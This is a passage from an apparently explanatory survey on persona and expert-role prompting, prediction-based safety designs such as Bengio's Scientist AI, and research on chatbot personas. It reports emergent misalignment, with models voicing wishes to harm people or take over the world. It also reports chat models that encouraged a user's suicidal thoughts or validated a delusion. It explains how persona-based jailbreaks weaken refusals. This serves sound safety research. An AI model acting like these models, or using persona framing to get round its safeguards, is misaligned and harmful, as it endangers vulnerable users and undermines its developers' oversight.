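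They also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In another test, they showed the model a few Python programs, which no author in its training data could have written, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved a few. All of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Models improved slowly at this as they got larger.

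The project is a fair test of what a model loses when it is restricted to the past, and of how well developers can filter its data. It provides little evidence about hostile authors, because the model is too weak for anyone to ask it for superhuman work. The conversational version also isn't purely a product of old text, since a modern Claude model graded its answers during post-training.

### Doubts about the argument

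The argument assumes that a model weighs explanations for a text roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Imran and colleagues found that current models under-react to evidence. If a model moved its log odds only 40% as far as it should in the earlier example, the hostile AI's share for the least likely request would be 9% instead of 99%. Under-reacting therefore gives current models some protection, but larger models generally came closer to Bayes' rule, so the protection may not last.

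There is also little direct evidence. Hubinger and colleagues rely mainly on the essay that GPT-3.5 attributed to "an AI writer", but post-training may explain that attribution. Their request for a full solution to alignment produced generalities, with no sign of a scheming author. Critics have suggested that a request far outside the training data may produce poor text that no coherent author, human or artificial, would write. This seems to be the better description of models from that period.

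Even a model that reasons well about authorship might choose a harmless explanation. Given astonishingly good research, it could infer a world in which the field started earlier or attracted more people, which Hubinger and colleagues mention as a possibility. It could also infer an AI author that does what its developers want. The AI-written proofs of 2026 came from systems that companies had built and directed for that purpose, so a model that learns from them has evidence that excellent mathematics comes from useful AI. Inferring that an AI author is hostile requires a separate argument, and this is the weakest step for any field where AI systems already publish good work.

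The argument also applies only to models that still predict text. The strongest systems of 2026 have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which can produce superhuman answers without any prediction of who would have written them. Hubinger and colleagues say that none of their safety measures apply if that training turns a model into something other than a predictor.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

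Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that the trouble begins with imitation. People wrote the training text while pursuing goals, he says, so a model that reproduces their patterns also reproduces their goals. Careful prompting determines which authors the model imitates. As an alternative, Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that does not imitate authors.

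*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. Before training, software rewrites the data as statements that are either true or false. Most documents become records of what somebody said, and only measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as facts. A forum post about the heated ring would become "a user wrote that the hole gets narrower", which is true even though the user was wrong.

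For every claim that somebody made, the system must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. "The hole gets narrower" is then one possible explanation for the posts, alongside others, such as a common misconception. Measurements of real rings are evidence against it. A user can ask how probable the claim is, whereas someone prompting a base model can ask only what some author would write. If the design worked, it would remove a basic limit of prompting for an expert's answer, which is that the model also reproduces the expert's mistakes.

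The system has three main parts. A predictor gives the probability of a statement in a given context. An explainer proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the question, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Ordinary software then withholds the answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It even rules out choosing between two versions of the predictor by how accurate they proved in use. The predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing an answer. If publishing any one of several answers would make it true, the surrounding software, not the network, chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

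The safety argument ends in a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before any training, among all those that fit the data equally well. C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the usefulness of the bound depends on the real values. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false assurances that agree with one another, and few predictors would give them by accident. They argue that C is modest because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

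LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that others build on top of the predictor. The paper also gives requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but no finished method. This is a large gap because the rest of the design depends on that separation. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data would be claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system would learn to judge facts in these other fields, but this has yet to be tested.

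Some of the older worries also apply here. The predictor might explain its data by positing a hidden actor with a strategy, much as a base model might attribute a text to a hostile AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would lead to serious harm only through the same rare pattern of coordinated errors. They also concede that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, which the explainer would never reveal.

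LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026. The first product is meant to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions it rates as too risky.

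That is a smaller job than answering questions no person can answer, and it may suit the design better. In the introduction to an interview recorded in April 2026, Wiblin (2026) reports Bengio's view that the same predictor could also become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply, according to Wiblin, that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

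## Telling a chat model that it is an expert

Most people who want an expert's answer now ask a chatbot, and many begin with a sentence such as "You are a world-class physicist". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that recommend giving the model a role. Naming the expert is less work than writing the expert's document, but in tests with known answers it has rarely made chat models more accurate. It often makes their answers longer and more technical, which readers can easily mistake for accuracy.

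### Why the sentence may add little

In the earlier example of experts, laypeople and jokers, making it certain that the author was an expert would have raised a base model's accuracy from 32% to 90%. Suppose post-training has already given 97% of the weight to a careful author who is right 90% of the time, and 3% to a layperson who is right 40% of the time. The model then answers 88.5% of questions correctly, so making the careful author certain would add only 1.5 points. Asking it to answer as a layperson could lower its accuracy by 48.5 points. On this account, giving a chat model an expert role should improve its accuracy very little, but giving it an ignorant role should reduce it substantially.

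A role also only asserts expertise, like the boast that lowered accuracy in the example, whereas the solutions manual gives the model careful work to continue. A chat model has learned to treat the assertion as an instruction, and sounding like an expert is the easiest part of that instruction to follow.

Some evidence suggests that post-training starts from the right kind of author. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of two chat models that corresponds to their default persona. When the researchers pushed the internal activity of the matching base models in that direction, the models tended to complete phrases such as "My job is to" in the voice of helpful people.

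Post-training may also make models less responsive to signs of who is writing. Laubrock found that, on average, post-trained models were worse than their base versions at telling human-written from machine-written texts when both versions were given the same plain prompt. Only 8 of 18 comparisons showed this decline under all three wordings of the question. The models were explicitly asked to judge authorship, so the results are weak evidence about how a model uses the same signs when it answers a physics question.

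### Answers that another model preferred

An early test made expert roles look very effective. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used three hand-edited examples to get GPT-3.5 to invent a suitable expert for each of 52,000 instructions, then had it answer as that expert. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, shown in random order. It picked the expert's answer in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary answer in 23%.

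The expert answers averaged 138 words and the ordinary ones 108. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but an AI judge may favor longer answers even when they are no better. They also did not check the answers against known facts in this comparison.

The descriptions of the invented experts also contained hints about what to cover. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", the description of the physicist listed protons, neutrons, electrons, shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer ended with a passage on the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, which the ordinary answer left out. A user could have got that passage by asking about the forces. When Xu and colleagues instead used one fixed sentence telling the model to imagine it was an expert in the field, the average length stayed at 109 words. So the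 detailed descriptions, rather than the title of expert, seem to have made the answers longer.

### Tests with an answer key

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a role to the prompt did not improve their performance.

Basil and colleagues, at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, used harder questions. They took 198 PhD-level science questions from the test GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered every question 25 times with each prompt. Some prompts described the model as a world-class expert in the question's field, a neighbouring field or an unrelated one. Others described it as a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old "who thinks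 the moon is made of cheese."

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised any model's score, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. All five expert roles helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert added 8.9 percentage points.

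The ignorant roles lowered scores more, as the mixture example would lead us to expect. All three lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond. Yet the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points, which a child's knowledge can't explain. Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, and the gains of Gemini 2.0 Flash may be a quirk too.

A mismatched role can also stop a model from answering. When told it was an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A chatbot set up as a tax adviser could likewise refuse a question about chemistry.

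More specific roles have done slightly better. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in all. They wrote some prompts with one fixed expert per task, such as an expert in history. For others, a second model read each question and named an expert to fit it at three levels of detail, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilization. The fixed experts did not improve scores significantly overall, but the experts at the two more detailed levels did, and each step towards a narrower specialism added about 0.8 points.

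These averages combine very different results from different models. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse on none with experts at the middle level of detail. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks with the narrowest experts, twice as many as it improved on. A narrow role also works partly as a hint, because calling the model an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" tells it which piece of mathematics the question needs, much as AlphaCode's tags named a method.

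Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. These details lowered performance on average, and in the worst cases they lowered a score by almost 30 points. That figure partly reflects chance, because it is for the most harmful of 12 names or 6 colours on a task. Larger models were no more resistant. Inventing a biography for the expert, with a name and a home town, therefore risks lowering performance for no obvious benefit.

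Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the role makes the model focus on following instructions and recall facts less well, but they did not test this by examining the network's internals.

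Some of the drop in accuracy may come from a change in how the model gives its answers rather than from worse recall. With expert roles matched to the subject, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social science questions. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the role disrupted how the model answered, perhaps by leading it to discuss the options instead of choosing one.

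Medical roles have also lowered small models' scores on exam questions. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), telling models to respond as a practising physician gave worse results than the other prompt styles across five models and three datasets. Phi-3 Mini's score dropped from 48.0% to 26.5% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

### Whether the Wharton test could have found a benefit

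Mullens and Shen (2026) reply in *The Arrival of AGI? When Expert Personas Exceed Expert Benchmarks* that the Wharton design could not have detected a benefit from expert personas. Parts of the design support this objection. Every prompt, including the supposedly neutral one, ran under a system prompt that began "You are a very intelligent assistant". The test therefore compared an expert persona with an assistant that the prompt had already called very intelligent.

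People with a PhD in the relevant field score about 65% on GPQA Diamond, so a model that already scores higher would gain nothing by imitating one of them faithfully. The measurements were also fairly imprecise. The 95% interval for the engineering expert's 8.9-point gain ran from 3.3 to 14.8, so a true gain of one or two points would usually have gone unnoticed.

Still, "could not" is too strong, because the design did detect gains in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other studies also make a large, general benefit unlikely. Zheng and colleagues compared roles with no role and found no improvement. Luz de Araujo and colleagues made the same comparison with 43 times as many questions as Basil and colleagues used, and found no significant gain from fixed expert roles. Hu and colleagues found losses on a test that could have shown a gain.

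The gains that do appear are about as small as the ones the Wharton test would miss. In *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) told four models the exact clinical subject of each question and the certification level it was meant for, such as paramedic. This improved accuracy by at most 2.05% over an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning. Mullens and Shen are therefore right that the Wharton result leaves room for a small benefit. But the best evidence for one comes from prompts that also give the model information about the question, and that information may explain the gain.

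### More depth, less clarity

Multiple-choice tests leave out most of what people use chatbots for. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions written around 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them:

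| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Expert chosen to fit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The overall scores are almost identical because the chosen expert's greater depth and lower clarity roughly cancel out. Which matters more depends on the question. A cautious specialist's manner was useful when someone described three days of chest pain and asked whether to worry. On such requests for advice, the chosen expert scored 4.40 and the plain prompt 4.38. The extra terminology got in the way when someone asked how higher interest rates bring down inflation, and on questions of that kind the plain prompt scored 4.44 and the chosen expert 4.32.

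Xiao and colleagues used one answering model and one judge, and they warn that the judge may favor long answers and professional vocabulary. The answers were considerably longer when the model was given a specially chosen role.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, dealt with several of these problems. They collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, and wrote a second version of each without the role. To both versions they added the same one to three requirements that a program could check, such as using no commas or ending with a certain phrase. Eight models then responded. The table gives results for five of them, with depth marked from 1 to 5 by another model:

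| Model | Depth, no role | Depth, role | Met all requirements, no role | Met all requirements, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 75% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 85% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89% | 59% |

Most models gained depth, but all eight scored 17 to 30 points lower on following explicit requirements. A program checked those requirements, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop, and differences in length did not explain it either. The models broke rules about content, such as required words and length limits, more often than rules about layout, such as including a title. Ji and colleagues suggest that the tendency to elaborate like an expert competes with such rules.

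Length explains a good part of the added depth. In the Qwen models, which lengthened their answers most, the gain was 0.97 points before adjusting for length and 0.36 afterwards, which is still a real improvement. In one example, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis led the model to choose methods suited to rare cases and to warn that the usual fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury.

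Expert detail also gives a model more to make up. In 321 responses from the largest Qwen model that contained unsupported specifics, the most common kinds were statistics (33%) and named people or institutions (25%). The expert role had no clear effect on such claims once the researchers adjusted for length, but readers still get the longer answer, including any unsupported claims in it.

The same study shows that an AI judge's impression can be a poor measure of accuracy. Four judges from different companies marked the same 200 pairs of answers. All four rated the expert versions as more complete, but they disagreed about which versions were more factually accurate. The Qwen and Gemini judges slightly favoured the expert versions, while the GPT and Claude judges favoured the versions without a role.

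### Roles that change a decision

A role can have a large effect when the answer depends on how cautious to be. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with suspected strokes and 201 people with more routine complaints. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy on the emergency cases by about 20 points and lowered it on the routine cases by about 10.

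These roles also made the models call more cases emergencies. A nurse who sent every patient to hospital, including those with colds, would catch every emergency without being any better at diagnosis. Much of the gain may therefore come from a lower threshold for calling a case an emergency, which helps in an emergency department but does harm in a family practice.

Adjectives did not reliably control that threshold. One model sent more patients to emergency care as a "cautious" physician than as a "bold" one (72% against 69%), while another did the opposite (85% against 87%).

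Abdullahi and colleagues also had three clinicians compare answers to patients' questions about safety. When they were at least moderately confident, the clinicians preferred the answers the model gave in a medical role 77.5% of the time. In the triage cases, they had little confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about which reasoning was better. The clinicians co-authored the study and saw only cases in which three AI judges had agreed on a winner, so their preferences may not hold for typical answers.

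### What to write instead

For a factual question, the user can leave out the role and concentrate on the question. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton report, told Knowledge at Wharton that for factual work the role "doesn't really matter, so don't overcomplicate it". To get the bore of the heated ring from a chat model, the user can give the size, the material and the two temperatures and ask for the working, without a solutions manual. If the subject is ambiguous, naming it gives the model any hint that a specialist's title would have contained. Relevant documents are likely to help more than a title. Ge and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 4.59% over ordinary document search when they combined their prompts with documents from the right clinical subject.

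A role is worth trying for advice if its priorities suit the situation, but stating those priorities as well is safer. For example, someone with chest pain could ask which symptoms would make the problem urgent, what else might explain the pain, and what a doctor could learn only from an examination. The user should look up any statistic, study or institution the answer relies on.

A professional role can also make it easier to forget that an AI is answering. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models to explain where their expertise came from. They said they were AI systems in more than 99% of responses without a professional role, but in only 36.2% with one. Some models said so far more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. Companies that give an advice service a professional role should therefore tell users outright that it is an AI.

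Roles are most useful for style. In tests by Hu and colleagues, matched expert roles raised one model's scores in five of the eight MT-Bench categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extracting information from a text. Its scores for coding, mathematics and the humanities fell. Mistral 7B did worse in all eight categories, so users have to test their particular model even for style. Roles also changed behaviour learned in post-training. On one test, a "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

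Hu and colleagues then trained models to adopt an expert's manner only for requests where it had helped. The trained Qwen2.5-7B used that manner for about 6% of the knowledge questions and about three quarters of the safety tests. Its combined score was 73.5, compared with 71.8 without roles and 72.2 with a matching expert role every time. A person can do the same by hand, using a role when asking for a letter or a lesson plan and leaving it out when asking for facts.

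A user can get the facts first and then ask for a rewrite in the expert's voice. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested a version of this, in which the model answered without a role and then revised its answer with one. This reduced the harm from irrelevant details for models with at least 70 billion parameters, but smaller models did worse than with the role alone. After any such rewrite, the user should check again that the text meets requirements such as a word limit.

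Users can test whether a role helps with their own work by collecting questions with known answers and asking them with and without the role. They should also test several rewordings of a neutral prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to see how much results change with wording alone. If the expert prompt scores no better than the best few paraphrases, the role itself has probably contributed nothing. The count of gained and lost answers described earlier shows whether a difference between two prompts could be luck.

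Open questions need a different check. The user can hide which prompt produced each answer, compare answers of similar length, and score accuracy, clarity and compliance with the instructions separately. One impressive answer is weak evidence that a role helps in general, because Basil and colleagues found that a role could greatly raise or lower a model's accuracy on individual questions even when the average hardly changed.

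## What prompting reveals about the character of deployed models

A role in the prompt competes with the role a chat model already has. The model writes as the Assistant unless something in the conversation calls for another speaker. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model this default much as a prompt gives a base model an author to simulate. In their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training selects one of them and refines its traits. On this account, one can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

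### Training examples as evidence about a character

On this account, a training example teaches a response to one request and is also evidence about what sort of character gives that response. Training on it should therefore make the Assistant more like that character in general.

The main evidence is a result from 2025 known as emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a language model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the network starts out almost certain that the Assistant is careful, and then sees one answer with a security hole that nobody asked for:

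| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding the hole unasked | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 98% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Careless programmer | 1.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Saboteur | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

The saboteur's habits other than writing bad code also become more likely. Real training moves a model much less than this. Models with emergent misalignment still behave well most of the time, but they give malicious answers more often than before.

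The same calculation suggests a remedy. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often and the weights would not have changed. When researchers rewrote the requests in the training data to ask for insecure code and left the answers unchanged, the model no longer became broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this method, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully on stage rather than for bullying. The remedy is only partial. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models trained this way still picked up unwanted behaviour.

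One critic objects that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from people who don't know better, so a model trained on it might have become incompetent and stayed kind. Defenders reply that the code in the experiment looks deliberate, because the model fills in only a few lines and puts a vulnerability in them every time. The objection still has some force, since the explanation came after the result. The objection is harder to apply to a related experiment, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the early 1880s. Most people who used such bird names lived in the nineteenth century, and it is hard to see why the training would have led to that answer unless the model had linked both to a type of writer.

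Plain statements about the Assistant also change its behaviour. One model was trained on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Even stories about other characters can have this effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports training a model only on third-person stories about humans. In some of them, helpful and friendly people talked about crows under certain conditions, and the Assistant acquired the same habit. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, so the model apparently treated it as another character of the same type.

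### Human habits and borrowed plots

Chatbots also behave in ways that make sense for a character drawn from human writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when it did, so its developers are unlikely to have deliberately trained it to panic.

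This is the weakest part of the case, because any system trained on human text will repeat human phrases, whether or not it represents a character who would use them. Claude Opus 4 provides a more informative example. When researchers started its private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its post-training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The model seems to have taken the character's missing goal from the most familiar story available.

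### How little the first prompts specified

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that the original Assistant consisted mostly of such gaps. When developers first asked base models to predict what a helpful AI assistant would write, no such assistant existed, so no document recorded what one was like. A prompt such as the one by Askell and colleagues showed that the character was polite and accurate. Further training asked it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither gave the model much idea of who was speaking, or why, and it had to invent the rest from whatever was to hand. As people wrote about chatbots, their descriptions entered the training data of later models and filled in the character a little more.

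If this is right, public writing about treacherous AI might help produce it. Evan Hubinger replied to nostalgebraist that post-training would far outweigh any such effect. He guessed that if a model had only a good and a bad persona to choose from, more discussion of the dangers might shift the odds by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training shifts them by many orders of magnitude more. janus answered that correcting a model can have side effects. Suppose new base models tend to imitate Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, and a developer penalises every mention of it. The model may learn not to mention Sydney but still tend to imitate it, and may become more deceptive in general.

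There is some evidence that pre-training has a lasting influence. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers increased the share of pre-training text that describes AI systems behaving either badly or well. The finished assistants shifted in the corresponding direction despite their post-training. Hubinger's toy case may still correctly show which force is stronger in a heavily trained commercial model. The first assistants also had more gaps than current ones. Developers now write long specifications, and Marks and colleagues regard Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly as an attempt to describe a kind of character that earlier fiction had not supplied.

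### Finding traits inside the network

If the Assistant is one character among many, a network should represent its traits in the same way as other characters' traits. Anthropic's work on persona vectors, published in 2025, gave researchers a simple way to look for them. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers record the network's internal activity while it writes answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

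v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

The result is a direction, v, in the network's internal activity. Adding a multiple of v while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Measuring activity along v gives a warning when a prompt or further training is pushing the model toward the trait. The 2025 work did this for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

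*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found these directions in an open model, OLMo-3, after just 0.22% of its pre-training. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed, but the early directions were still largely effective for steering the finished chat model. The study covered only four traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that probes could read emotion from base models as accurately as from their post-trained versions.

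The same kind of evidence helps explain emergent misalignment. Researchers found an internal feature that controlled much of the bad behaviour in a misaligned version of GPT-4o. In ordinary documents, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, which supports the view that the training had moved the model towards a familiar type of villain. Marks and colleagues caution that features learned in pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned later, in which case the studies would overstate how much the two stages share.

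### Locating the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* extends the method from single traits to whole characters. The researchers had three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. Another model removed the answers that were out of character. The researchers then averaged the internal activity separately for answers that fully adopted the role and for answers in which the model still called itself an AI, so one role could give two averages. This produced 377 to 463 averages per model, each a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

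They then looked for the directions in which these points differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to explain 70% of the variation. The direction that explained the most variation had ghosts, bards and hermits at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. All three models ordered the roles along it in nearly the same way, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity of the default Assistant minus the average over the fully adopted roles. This axis is similar to the direction that explained the most variation.

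For Gemma, the researchers also recorded the base model's activity on the same answers and found that its main directions were almost identical to the chat model's. The base model was only reading text that the chat model had written, so this result shows that it distinguishes the characters but gives little evidence of how often it would write as each of them.

Pushing a chat model away from the Assistant persona made it more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it, but after a push it said it was born in São Paulo. A harder push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

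### Conversations that move a model off its default

A user can cause the same movement through conversation alone. To find out which conversations do this, the researchers had other AI systems play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing tasks, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved furthest when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, disclosed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice.

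The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on its earlier position. This means a practical question can return a model to its usual range. In one conversation that began with an unethical role, a series of requests for ordinary explanations did this for Qwen, which then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

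A role far from the Assistant does not always produce harmful answers. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening turns in different roles, position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn. Answers from close to the Assistant's end were very rarely harmful.

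Some of the conversations were alarming, even though nobody in them had tried to make the model misbehave. A simulated user who believed that Qwen was becoming conscious mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. Llama claimed a special relationship with a user in distress, and later failed to recognise the user's suicidal thoughts and even encouraged them.

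### Limiting the movement

The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a floor on how far the model can move from the Assistant:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal activity at one layer of the network, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that axis, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes, so the cap doesn't affect a model while it is behaving as the Assistant.

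Capping worked best on several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to obtain them. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the cap, Qwen hedged about its own consciousness, and Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

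The 60% reduction is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and reported the best one on the same tests. This favours lucky settings, just as choosing the best of 20 prompts does. A 60% reduction would also leave a lot of harm, since these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without the cap and would still succeed 26% to 35% of the time with it.

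The ability tests may also have missed the cap's main drawback. None of them asked for fiction or role-play, although requests for a particular voice are among the things that move a model along the axis. A cap that keeps Llama from joining in a delusion could also make it write duller fiction or simulate survey respondents less accurately. Only someone who controls the network can apply the cap, and the researchers have not tried it on a leading commercial model or on one trained to reason at length.

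### Why other personas can weaken safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a deployed model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work on the same principle as the solutions manual. Refusing is one of the Assistant's traits, so context that makes a different speaker more likely can make refusal less likely. The three models in *The Assistant Axis* gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of plain harmful requests, and to a far higher share when the prompt supplied a persona that would comply. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to these persona prompts, usually because the models redirected their answers towards something harmless.

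The same prompting that makes a model answer as an expert can therefore also undo its safeguards. Developers can't simply remove a model's sensitivity to context, because users rely on it when they ask for a contract in a lawyer's style or dialogue for a villain. Personas don't explain every jailbreak. Some meaningless strings of characters also weaken refusals, though they aren't plausible evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues suspect that these strings exploit faults in the network, causing it to portray the Assistant poorly.

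Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. They prove that if the ill-behaved part has any weight at all, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as that part. The prompt length required grows with the logarithm of how rare the bad behaviour is, so making that behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to the length.

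The proof assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, that the ill-behaved part misbehaves regardless of the preceding text, and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. It also assumes that the network stays fixed and nothing else intervenes. Deployed systems break several of these assumptions. They limit the length of a conversation, and separate programs can block requests or answers. Activation capping changes the network's activity while it runs, and Wolf and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods from their analysis. The clean division into two parts is also doubtful, because Imran and colleagues found that language models update much less than Bayes' rule requires. The theorem gives developers a good reason to put safeguards outside the model, but it does not prove that any particular product is unsafe.

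### Whether the Assistant explains everything

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that portrays it might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views, which differ in where they locate the goals behind a chatbot's behaviour:

| View | What has goals | Would understanding the Assistant be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters; the network runs them as a computer runs programs | Yes, apart from simple additions such as a content filter |
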